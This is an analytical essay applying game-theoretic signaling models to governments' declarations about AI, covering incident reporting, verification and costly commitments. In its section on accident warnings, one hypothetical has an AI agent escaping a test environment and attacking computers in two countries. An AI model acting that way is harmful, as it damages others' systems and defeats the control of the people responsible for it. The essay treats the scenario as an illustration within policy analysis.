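# Cheap talk, costly signals and self-binding in states' declarations about AI

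## Why a rival doubts what a state says about its AI

Signaling theory is the part of game theory that studies situations where one party has information another needs but also has reasons to distort it. Economists developed the theory for job applicants and house buyers, and political scientists applied it to threats and promises between states. The same problem arises with the statements governments now make about artificial intelligence, to their publics and to each other. A government that reads a rival's statement about AI must decide whether to slow its own programmes, carry on as before or speed up, and it can check very little of what it reads.

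### Intent and process

Some of these statements are declarations of intent, which set out what a state will or will not use AI for. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares this wording with the two governments' broader statements of 2026. Other statements are declarations of process, which describe how a state tests, approves, supervises or releases AI. For example, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to give the US government information about their safety mitigations.

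The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, lists what outsiders would have to be confident of before they could call a company or a military benign. Some conditions concern process, such as that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves take its technology, and that its statements about testing and mitigation are complete and accurate. The others are closer to intent. Outsiders would have to be confident that the developer's statements about how it uses AI are true, that it has no present plan to harm others, and that they would see signs early enough to react if its plans changed. This last condition is very demanding because it requires evidence about decisions nobody has made yet.

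A rival cannot infer a state's intentions from how carefully it tests its AI, or the reverse. Even if a state tests an autonomous weapon carefully and describes the tests honestly, the testing makes the weapon more effective against its neighbours. A state that means no harm may test so badly that an accident causes harm anyway. Claims about testing are still easier for a sceptic to check, because testing involves staff, documents and results that somebody could in principle examine, while an intention about a war that has not started leaves no such evidence.

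### Why nobody can count it

Nuclear arms control avoided much of this problem by counting things. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. Inspectors could then choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to protect its secrets, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. While inspections ran, they could therefore expose a false statement about how many warheads a missile carried. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) reports that the treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026.

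*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method exists for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that people can understand, has not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

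The obvious alternative is to count chips and data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals to control advanced chips much as nuclear treaties control fissile material, and reports one argument that this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that a big training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. But the same cluster can serve a university project, a commercial product, an intelligence agency and an army. A chip count could test a promise about the size of a training run but not one about how the finished model is used, and declarations of intent are mostly promises about use. To go further, inspectors would have to look at the work running on the chips. A state that is telling the truth may still refuse an inspection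 that would prove it, because inspectors would also learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie.

A government can make a sincere statement about the AI on its territory and still be wrong. A missile force belongs to the government that makes declarations about it, but private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and their motives may diverge from those of their home state, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in a 2023 brief. When Washington and Beijing planned a channel for reporting AI incidents in autumn 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo observed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents to them.

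Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites the view of military scholars that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, and that estimates of missile numbers could not answer it. With AI, a rival faces the same question about the other side and has no reliable count to start from.

### What the rival wants to learn

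In the theory, the state that makes a declaration is the sender and its rival is the receiver. The sender has a type, a hidden trait that the receiver wants to learn. Real governments contain factions and change at elections, but two types are enough to show the main problem. A restrained state would use a lead in AI to protect itself, and an aggressive state would use it to coerce others.

An aggressive state also wants its rival to think it is restrained. A rival that believes this may slow its own programme or put off countermeasures, which benefits an aggressive state at least as much as a restrained one. Both types therefore have a motive to send the same message. Political scientists call this the incentive to misrepresent.

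In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon made states' incentive to misrepresent their willingness to fight central to his account of why they fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. In his model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing whether the other will fight. Fearon then lets the threatened state announce anything it likes beforehand, at no cost to either side. If some announcement led the first state to take less, every threatened state would make it, whether or not it was willing to fight, and the first state would learn nothing from it. The first state therefore takes the same amount whatever it hears (leaving aside cases where it picks the amount at random), and the risk of war does not change.

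On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, feigned restraint and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. The British foreign secretary may not have grasped the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder for Austria and Germany. Bethmann's deception is the closer match for AI, because declarations about AI are mostly assurances, or promises not to do harm, and a rival fears that the state making them is only pretending to be restrained.

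Fearon also gives the example of Japan before the war of 1904. Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians supposed, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they simply said so. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state with a secret AI programme is in much the same position, even if the programme is purely defensive.

### How far a statement should move a belief

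Doubt comes in degrees, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. The receiver starts with some belief that the sender is restrained. It then asks how often restrained states would make this statement, and how often aggressive states would:

$$P(\text{restrained} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{P(\text{restrained}) \times P(\text{statement} \mid \text{restrained})}{P(\text{statement})}$$

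The denominator counts every state that would make the statement, whether restrained or not, so the fraction is the share of those states that are restrained.

Suppose there are 200 states, 100 restrained and 100 aggressive, and a rival cannot tell which are which. It should start with a 50% belief that any given state is restrained. If 95 of the restrained states and 90 of the aggressive ones declare that they will use AI responsibly, hearing the declaration should raise that belief only to about 51%, because 95 of the 185 states that make it are restrained. A more demanding statement, made by 60 restrained states and only 20 aggressive ones, should raise the belief to 75%, because 60 of the 80 states that make it are restrained. All these rates are illustrative, and the true ones are unknown.

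How much a rival learns from a declaration depends on the ratio between the two rates. The bland declaration is almost uninformative because nearly every aggressive state makes it, as does nearly every restrained one. Silence is equally informative in both examples, since a state that stays silent has a one in three probability of being restrained. But only 15 of the 200 states decline to make the bland declaration, while 120 decline to make the demanding one. A rival will therefore seldom learn anything from a declaration that nearly every state makes, and when it does, it will usually be because a state declined to make it.

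A government's starting belief also matters. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is restrained, it should raise that to 25% on hearing the demanding statement. It can reasonably find the statement informative and still plan for the worst.

### Pooling and separating

In game theory, an equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently, given what the others do and believe. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver's belief about the sender's type does not change. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type. The declarations in the example fall between these extremes, with the bland one close to pooling and the demanding one only partly separating the types.

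For a signal to deter aggressive states but not others, it has to cost the aggressive ones more. The economist Michael Spence found this condition in the labour market in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer cannot observe workers' ability. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an abler worker one half, in money or effort. The less able worker will not get the education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. The abler worker will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Between those limits, education separates the two groups even though it makes nobody more productive. If it cost both groups the same, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer could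 not tell them apart.

Expense alone proves little about a state's AI policy, because a rich aggressive state can pay for a testing laboratory as easily as a rich restrained one. The rival has to ask how much a gesture would harm a state with something to hide. Opening military data centres to foreign inspectors would be awkward for any government, but far worse for one running a forbidden programme in them.

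One part of Spence's model applies poorly to rival states. The employer in the model hires repeatedly, sees how workers turn out and corrects its beliefs until they fit the facts. A government watching a single rival has few chances to correct its beliefs this way, and perhaps none before its most important decision.

Some of Spence's vocabulary came from international relations. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis had distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, equates these with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Spence changed the meanings somewhat, using "index" for traits that an applicant cannot alter and "signal" for those the applicant can, so the older texts need careful reading.

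### Revealing and binding

In Spence's example the worker's ability is fixed, and the signal lets the employer infer it. A statement can also be credible because it changes what the sender will later want to do. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) noted that truth is easier to prove than falsehood. A doctor can vouch for someone's health, for example, and an auditor for someone's income. A negotiator who wants others to believe something that is not yet true can make it true.

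In the example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth, so the buyer would walk away. The seller can believe this without knowing anything about the buyer's character, because the bet has visibly changed the buyer's incentive.

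Economists and political scientists call this self-binding. An aggressive state cannot truthfully reveal that it is restrained, but it can in principle bind itself to a promise about AI if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A binding cost may also outlast the leader who accepted it, whereas a rival learns little about the next government from proof that the present one is restrained. CSET sorts the costs a sender can take on into four kinds, by when the sender pays and whether it can recover the money.

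Schelling acknowledged the weak points. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. A negotiator who pledges reputation instead of money needs both the original position and the final outcome to be public, so the method fails when the outcome is inherently unobservable. This is a problem for promises about AI, because foreign audiences will not see inside a classified command system to learn whether a human decides on a nuclear launch or only approves what a machine recommends. A leader could stake a great deal of reputation on a promise that a human will decide, then break it without losing any, unless an insider talked. To encourage insiders to talk, Brundage proposes an international system of rewards for whistleblowers, which would cover militaries that secretly remove humans from lethal decisions, but concedes that its designers would have to avoid putting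 informants in great danger.

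## Theory: which costless AI statements say nothing, and which still inform

Most declarations about AI are what game theorists call cheap talk. A government gives up nothing by publishing one and faces no direct penalty if it later does the opposite. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a rival still shouldn't ignore all such statements, because listeners act on them and the speaker has to live with what the listeners do. If a misled listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

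In their example, a company has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability honestly and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from the claim. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general rule that if every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same order, the receiver will respond in the same way whatever it hears.

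Costless assurances about AI usually convey little, because restrained and aggressive states both want their rivals to relax and so have reason to give the same assurances. But governments also report accidents, define terms and settle procedures. Their interests can partly coincide on those subjects, so even costless statements can be informative.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) set out the standard model of talk between parties whose interests partly align. The sender observes a number *m* and sends a costless message about it, which may be false. The receiver then chooses an action *y*. Both sides want a higher *y* when *m* is higher, but their ideal actions differ.

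In the simplest version, which Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, works through for a manager and a firm's shareholders, *m* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal. Jiang's manager wants more investment than the shareholders do. A government that reports an accident wants a milder response than its rival does, so the sign of the gap *b* changes:

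$$\text{receiver's loss} = (y-m)^2 \qquad \text{sender's loss} = \big(y-(m-b)\big)^2$$

Both sides know *b*. If it is 0.1 and the receiver believes any number the sender gives, a sender that observes 0.5 will report 0.4 to get the response it prefers. A receiver that expects this will add 0.1 to every report, so the sender will subtract 0.2, and so on. No system of exact reports is therefore stable.

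Vaguer reports can still inform the receiver, because a sender with only a few messages to choose from may find that every available lie would move the response further than the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. The receiver answers with the middle of that interval.

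The boundaries have to satisfy one condition. A sender whose value lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, because otherwise senders close to the boundary would switch. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the two responses. For three successive boundaries this gives

$$a_{i+1}-a_i = (a_i-a_{i-1})-4b$$

so each interval is shorter than the one below it by 4*b*. The intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, which means that *N* of them are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

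### A worked example: reporting an AI incident

Let *m* be the severity of an accident involving a state's AI system. A rival would ignore an accident of severity 0. At severity 1, it would cut network links and put its forces on alert. The state that had the accident wants a response milder by 0.1, perhaps because it fears the rival will use the accident as an excuse to probe its systems.

With *b* at 0.1, each interval has to be 0.4 shorter than the one below. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, so they do not fit between 0 and 1. Two intervals fit, with lengths of 0.7 and 0.3. The state can call an incident "minor" when its severity is below 0.7 and "severe" above that, and the rival responds with 0.35 to "minor" and 0.85 to "severe". At a severity of exactly 0.7, the state would like a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. At 0.8 it would like 0.7, which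 is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it admits that the incident is severe.

The two governments could not agree to put the line at 0.5. The rival would then answer with 0.25 or 0.75, and a state would prefer to call any incident of severity below 0.6 minor. Once the rival allowed for that, its answers would rise to 0.3 and 0.8, and states would call incidents of up to 0.65 minor. The line would keep moving in smaller steps until it reached 0.7.

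In equilibrium, "severe" is a more precise report than "minor". "Severe" places the incident within a band 0.3 wide, while "minor" covers almost anything up to a fairly serious accident. A rival should therefore take an alarming report more or less at face value, but infer from a calm one only that the incident is not among the worst.

Even so, two crude messages are much better than silence, cutting the rival's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. The table gives the most that one round of talk can achieve at other gaps.

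| Gap in preferred response | Usable messages | Where the lines fall | Rival's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26, 0.49, 0.67, 0.81, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At a gap of 0.25, the line reaches 1, so the state calls every incident minor and the rival learns nothing. How much a costless report conveys therefore depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. The calculation does not include the sender's sincerity or the precision of its language.

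The sender's temptation to misreport also hurts the sender. In the example, its average loss is 0.041, but this would fall to 0.01 if it could guarantee exact reports. A government that wants a milder response than its rival wants to give would therefore still gain, on average, from a device that forced it to be truthful.

The figures in the table are upper limits, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words have no connection with the facts and the receiver ignores them. This equilibrium exists even if both sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin think it implausible between people who share a language, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two hostile governments may be more inclined to treat every message as noise.

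A longer conversation can convey slightly more than a single report. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024) describes a scheme devised by Krishna and Morgan in which the sender gives a rough report, the two sides hold a lottery that neither controls, and the sender adds detail only if the lottery comes out a certain way. The risk of being stuck with the rough report makes the sender more candid at the start. For the incident report, this reduces the rival's average loss only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.030. But such schemes can convey some information at gaps too large for a single report to convey any, up to about 0.35.

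The model also assumes that the rival knows how large the gap is. Suppose instead that the rival thinks it is equally likely to face a restrained state with a gap of 0.1 or an aggressive state with a gap of 0.3, which has more to hide. In equilibrium, the restrained state reports an incident as severe if its severity is above about 0.77, and the aggressive state only if it is above about 0.97. A report of a severe incident should then raise the rival's belief that the state is restrained from 50% to 88%, while a report of a minor one should lower it only to 44%. An admission can therefore be evidence about the sender as well as the accident, provided that aggressive states do have more to hide.

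### Talk that coordinates

Governments also talk about what they plan to do, and Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who meant it would want the listener to believe it. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests, because she wants to be where her friend goes and gains nothing by sending her friend to the wrong place.

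Some dealings between rival governments work this way. If two militaries want to keep their autonomous ships from colliding, each gains from announcing which side it will pass on and then passing on that side. Each also gains from naming the office that will answer urgent calls about AI failures, provided both want those calls to get through.

A costless promise to slow down military AI, however, is empty if two governments each prefer to push ahead whatever the other does. Farrell and Rabin give payoffs for a similar case, a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners each choose high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that one gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner therefore does better with low effort whatever the other chooses. A promise of high effort fails both tests, because the speaker will not want to keep it and would like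 the other to believe it anyway.

### Two audiences for one statement

Governments seldom speak to a rival alone. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) modelled a sender that knows which of two states of the world is true and talks to two listeners, either privately or in public. In private, the sender tells a listener the truth only if it benefits from being honest with that listener in both states. In public, it can lose from honesty with one listener and still tell the truth, as long as it benefits overall across the two listeners in each state.

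Suppose a government's AI programme is either strong or weak, and the government always wants its rival to think the programme weak and its investors to think it strong. Neither audience can then learn anything from a private conversation. But suppose the government makes a single statement to both. If the programme is strong, the government gains 3 with investors and loses 1 with the rival by being honest, and if it is weak, the government gains 3 with the rival and loses 1 with investors. Honesty leaves the government better off in both cases, so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

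An audience can also make talks less informative. A government might be able to speak frankly to a rival in private but not in front of its own voters. Farrell and Gibbons give summit meetings and treaty negotiations as examples, and write that fully public talks might leave "only vacuous posturing". A public statement about AI is therefore not always more credible than a private one. A rival has to consider who else is listening and whether that audience makes the speaker more or less frank.

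The model also offers an explanation for bland official language. Suppose that when the government is vague, the rival assumes the programme is weak and the investors assume it is strong. The government already has what it wants from both, so it would rather stay vague even though both would believe a clear public statement.

These results change when a sender can certify its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences*, a later reply to Farrell and Gibbons, shows that mutual discipline then disappears, but a sender may reveal everything to each audience in private even when it would not in public. A government that can document a test result might therefore be more forthcoming in confidential exchanges than in a press release.

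### A reputation for honest diplomacy

In the models so far, the sender speaks only once. *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) treats diplomacy as cheap talk repeated indefinitely between states whose situations keep changing. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. A state may therefore admit that an issue matters little to it, and give way, so that others will believe it when an issue matters a great deal.

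A simple inequality shows when this should work. Let *g* be what a state gains from a lie, *q* the probability that others discover it and *V* the value of being believed in future. The state tells the truth if

$$qV > g$$

Being believed has to be worth more than twice the gain from lying if others would discover half of all lies, and more than fifty times the gain if they would discover one lie in fifty.

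This is a serious limitation for AI. Thousands of people can test a publicly released model, so others will probably notice a false statement about it, but they may never notice one about a classified targeting system. *V* could also fall sharply. A state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on rivals at little risk, may expect to have little need for anyone's trust afterward.

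### Statements that give something up

A statement can also inform because making it means giving up a benefit that only some types of state are willing to lose. Trager applies this to demands in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*. A state that asks for a large concession might get it, but is less likely to get a smaller one without a fight.

Suppose a full concession is worth 10 and a partial one 6. The adversary grants a full demand half the time and a partial demand nine times in ten. A refusal leads to conflict, which is worth 5 to a resolved state and 0 to an unresolved one. The unresolved state expects 5 from the full demand and 5.4 from the partial one, so it makes the partial demand. The resolved state expects 7.5 from the full demand and 5.9 from the partial one, so it makes the full demand. The adversary can therefore tell the states apart by their demands, even though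 both demands are only words.

In an earlier article, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), Trager models a threatened state that can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. Costless statements by an adversary can then change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. Making such statements can also be dangerous, and some resolved states in the model keep quiet even though speaking would have prevented a war.

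This helps threats more than assurances. A government that announces a new AI weapon invites its rivals to arm against it, so it gives something up. A government that announces it will never build one invites its rivals to relax, which benefits it whether or not the announcement is true. For an assurance to be informative, the government has to give up something else. It could, for instance, insist that any agreement on military AI include inspections of both sides' data centres, and so risk losing a weaker agreement that its rival would have signed at once. A government that only wanted to look restrained would take the weaker agreement. But a government that wanted no agreement at all might also insist on inspections if it was confident that the other side would refuse.

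### Sorting statements about AI

The table shows how often restrained and aggressive states might make each kind of statement. The last column uses Bayes' rule to show how strongly a rival would believe the sender is restrained after hearing the statement, starting from 50%. The rates for admissions come from the incident model with an unknown gap and are the share of incidents that each type would call severe. The other rates are guesses, and only the differences between them matter much.

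| Kind of statement | Restrained states | Aggressive states | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim that every state professes | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| A promise in undefined terms | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| A pledge whose breach nobody could see | 80% | 75% | 52% |
| A private assurance about distant intentions | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| A warning of an accident that threatens both sides | 80% | 70% | 53% |
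| An admission that an incident was severe | 23% | 3% | 88% |
| A specific claim that outsiders could prove false | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| An agreed definition | 70% | 50% | 58% |

Nearly every state makes the bland declaration that AI should be safe, peaceful and beneficial. A government can still convey something by making comparisons. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller who has two goods and cares only that the customer buys one of them. The customer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that either good is excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller earns the same from both. In the same way, a government that wants its rival to stay calm about everything might credibly say that it worries more about AI in cyber operations than about AI in logistics. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because if the seller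 earned slightly more from one good, the recommendation might reflect profit instead of quality.

Words such as "major" and "appropriate" cause a different problem when nobody has defined them. A report can be coarse and still inform if both sides know what its terms mean. The best available report in the worked example has only two grades, but both sides know that "severe" starts at 0.7. If a government promises to report "major" incidents without defining the term, it can decide after each accident that this one was not major. A promise of "appropriate" human oversight is even weaker, because almost any arrangement would satisfy it. Aggressive states can sign such promises nearly as readily as restrained ones.

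Even a clear pledge can tell a rival little if nobody could see the state break it, as with a promise about a classified command system. The guesses leave a small difference between states that would keep the pledge and states that would break it, because some officials dislike lying and some fear leaks. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but that is weak evidence about a hostile intelligence service.

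Private assurances about the distant future are weak because no other audience hears them and the speaker may have left office before anyone can test them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two difficulties that apply to any such promise. First, AI may itself change the balance of power, so a state's conduct under today's constraints is a poor guide to its conduct without them. Second, a state's type can change as leaders are replaced or acquire new ambitions. Private talk about present facts, such as what went wrong in an exercise last week, avoids both difficulties and may well be franker than public statements.

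Costless talk should work best for warnings about accidents. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and starts attacking computers in both countries, the state that lost control of it wants the rival to block the agent and not mistake the attack for a deliberate one. The two states may want almost the same response, so the warning can be detailed. Aggressive states would send it almost as often as restrained ones, which is why the table shows hardly any change in the rival's belief about the sender's type. The rival does learn about the accident, since a state would rarely issue such a warning if nothing had happened.

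The exception is a state that has attacked deliberately and may want to pass the attack off as a malfunction. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed any damage is hard to explain as a cover story, because a deliberate attacker would usually rather stay undetected. An explanation that arrives after the victim has traced the attack is much less credible. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing planned in autumn 2026 would be most useful for early warnings.

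Sometimes a government says something about its AI that damages its own position, such as that a deployed system failed, a programme is behind schedule or a commander ignored the rules. A state with more to hide will do this less often, so a rival can learn from the admission, but only if it is sure that the admission really is against the government's interest. A government may want to look weak to slow down a competitor. It may also want to look dangerous, and Brundage points out that militaries might deliberately raise the perceived threat from an AI system to deter rivals.

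Outsiders can disprove a specific claim more easily than a vague one. A single leaked document could disprove "No model above this size has been released without this test", but almost no discovery could disprove "We test our models thoroughly". Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a sign of how hard it is to check even a narrow technology. The scandal also shows the value of figures, because researchers could measure the cars' emissions on the road and compare them with the official limits. The 20% in the table rests on the assumption that an aggressive state would usually be lying and would run a real risk of exposure, so a specific claim is no better than a vague one if exposure is unlikely.

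The theory gives a stronger result when senders can prove their claims. Sobel explains it with senders who can withhold information but cannot lie, and who all want the receiver to rate them as highly as possible. The sender with the best record publishes it. The next best then has to publish too, or the receiver will class it with the senders below. This continues until silence looks like an admission of a bad record. The process can break down among states, because a restrained government may keep a good record secret to protect its military plans, so its silence proves little.

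Ability is also easier to prove than inability. In Sobel's example, a pianist can show that she plays at least this well but not that she plays no better, since she might be making mistakes on purpose. Similarly, a state can demonstrate that its AI finds flaws in software, but it cannot demonstrate in the same way that its AI is unable to attack a power grid, which is often the assurance a rival wants.

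Agreed definitions make no claim about anyone's conduct, so they reveal only a little about a state's type. An aggressive state is somewhat less likely to accept a clear definition, because it loses the freedom to reinterpret its promises later. Definitions are mostly useful afterwards, when a report of a "severe" incident means the same thing to both governments. In the worked example, if two governments agree on a threshold of 0.5 with no penalties behind it, but their interests support only 0.7, incidents between the two values will tend to go unreported.

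### Pledging what a state would do anyway

Some pledges are costless because the state already wants to do what it promises. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions may be an example. Neither an aggressive leader nor a restrained one wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so both would make the promise and both might keep it. A rival should therefore learn almost nothing from the promise about which type of leader it faces.

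The listening state may still learn something useful, because its own decision about automation depends on what the other side will do with its launch systems. Whether the other side is aggressive in general is a separate question. Farrell and Rabin analyse a similar situation, using an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 8. With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the other hunter will do the same is above 87.5%.

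In the AI version of the stag hunt, keeping humans in control corresponds to hunting the stag, and automating corresponds to hunting rabbits. Each government would rather keep humans in control if the other does, but fears being the slower side if the other automates. A pledge of human control is therefore self-committing, since a state that expects its rival to believe and match the pledge will want to keep it. But the pledge is not self-signaling, because a state that secretly planned to automate would also want its rival to stay with slower human decisions. Aumann concluded that such a statement should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that talk would do much to help the hunters cooperate.

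How much the pledge could change a rival's choice depends on how close the rival already is to the threshold. Suppose 90% of states that will keep human control make the pledge, as do 70% of states that will not. A rival that starts 85% confident that the other state will keep human control should become about 88% confident, which is just enough to make human control its own better choice. A rival that starts at 50% should move to 56% and automate anyway. If Aumann is right and states that plan to automate would make the pledge just as often, neither rival should change its estimate.

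The pledge can therefore help two governments that nearly trust each other on this subject, but it does very little for others. It also works only if each side prefers to keep human control when the other does. If one of them would gain from automating no matter what the other did, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the pledge is as uninformative as the promise of high effort.

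## Four ways to make an AI declaration costly

If a rival doesn't believe a government's costless assurance about AI, the government can attach a cost to it. How much the rival then learns from the assurance depends on when the government incurs the cost and whether it can avoid it by keeping its word.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat or commitment credible. A leader can tie hands by creating a cost that arises later, and only if the leader fails to follow through. Fearon's main example is the audience cost, which is voters' punishment of a leader who backs down. A leader can also sink costs by spending money upfront that cannot be recovered, for instance on mobilising troops.

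A sunk cost doesn't change a state's later choice to keep or break its promise, because a state that has spent 5 on a gesture has lost the 5 either way. The rival can only learn from the gesture what kind of state would think it worth 5. Tying hands does change the choice by adding a cost to breaking the promise, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer, so a large enough cost can hold even an aggressive state to its promise.

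In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why for tied hands. A leader who will fight won't lose reputation by backing down, and so can stake as much of it as possible. Staking only a little therefore looks weak, so a bluffer has to risk a great deal or give up the bluff. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tied hands carry a greater risk of war.

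These results hold for pure cases. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of victory. States can bluff in a model that includes both effects. Fearon had already noted that the logic against bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case.

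### Quek's two missing mechanisms

Fearon's distinction combines two questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates them and identifies two combinations that international relations scholars had not named. The table shows all four combinations for a cost of 5, assuming that a sender can recover a reducible cost in full. The AI examples come from CSET's 2023 brief, which applied Quek's scheme to AI.

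| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Final cost if it keeps its word | Final cost if it breaks its word | CSET's AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | 5 | 5 | Large investments in test facilities |
| Installment cost | Later | 5 | 5 | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Tying hands | Later | 0 | 5 | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Reducible cost | Now | 0 | 5 | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

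Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money spent on building the base is a sunk cost, which a government has not yet incurred if it has only announced the base. The money needed to guard and staff the base for years afterwards is an installment cost. Quek roughly estimates that keeping nuclear weapons at one such base costs about $260 million a year.

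Some installment costs are unavoidable, as when dismantling a facility would cost more than running it. Others continue only if the sender keeps paying. A government that promises ten years of funding for AI verification can cancel it in the second year, so a rival has to judge whether the promise is credible before it can draw any conclusion from the funding. Quek notes that a sender may have to tie its hands to make this kind of installment cost believable.

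A reducible cost is money or effort that the sender gets back by doing what it said. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them at once and recovers part of the cost if war comes, because fewer of its people die. The shelters make its threat to fight more credible even if they don't improve its chances of winning. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Quek counts both the evacuation and the hospital order as reducible costs. Khrushchev received the hospital report, along with other intelligence, just before he proposed a settlement.

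For an assurance, Patell and Guest write, the state must instead recover its costs by not exploiting its advantage. A bomb shelter is therefore useless as a promise of peace, because the state benefits from it only in war.

Only tying hands and reducible costs make breaking a promise more costly than keeping it, so only they can bind an aggressive state. Sunk and installment costs can at most reveal what type of state it already is. Tying hands relies on someone being willing and able to impose the cost later. With a reducible cost, the state has already paid and does not get the money back if it breaks its promise. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that improved credibility even when they were low.

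### Do the AI examples fit?

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to make good on its word. This definition covers tying hands and reducible costs but leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender pays even if it keeps its word. A reader who applied it to all four types of signal could easily mistake an expensive AI programme for a binding promise.

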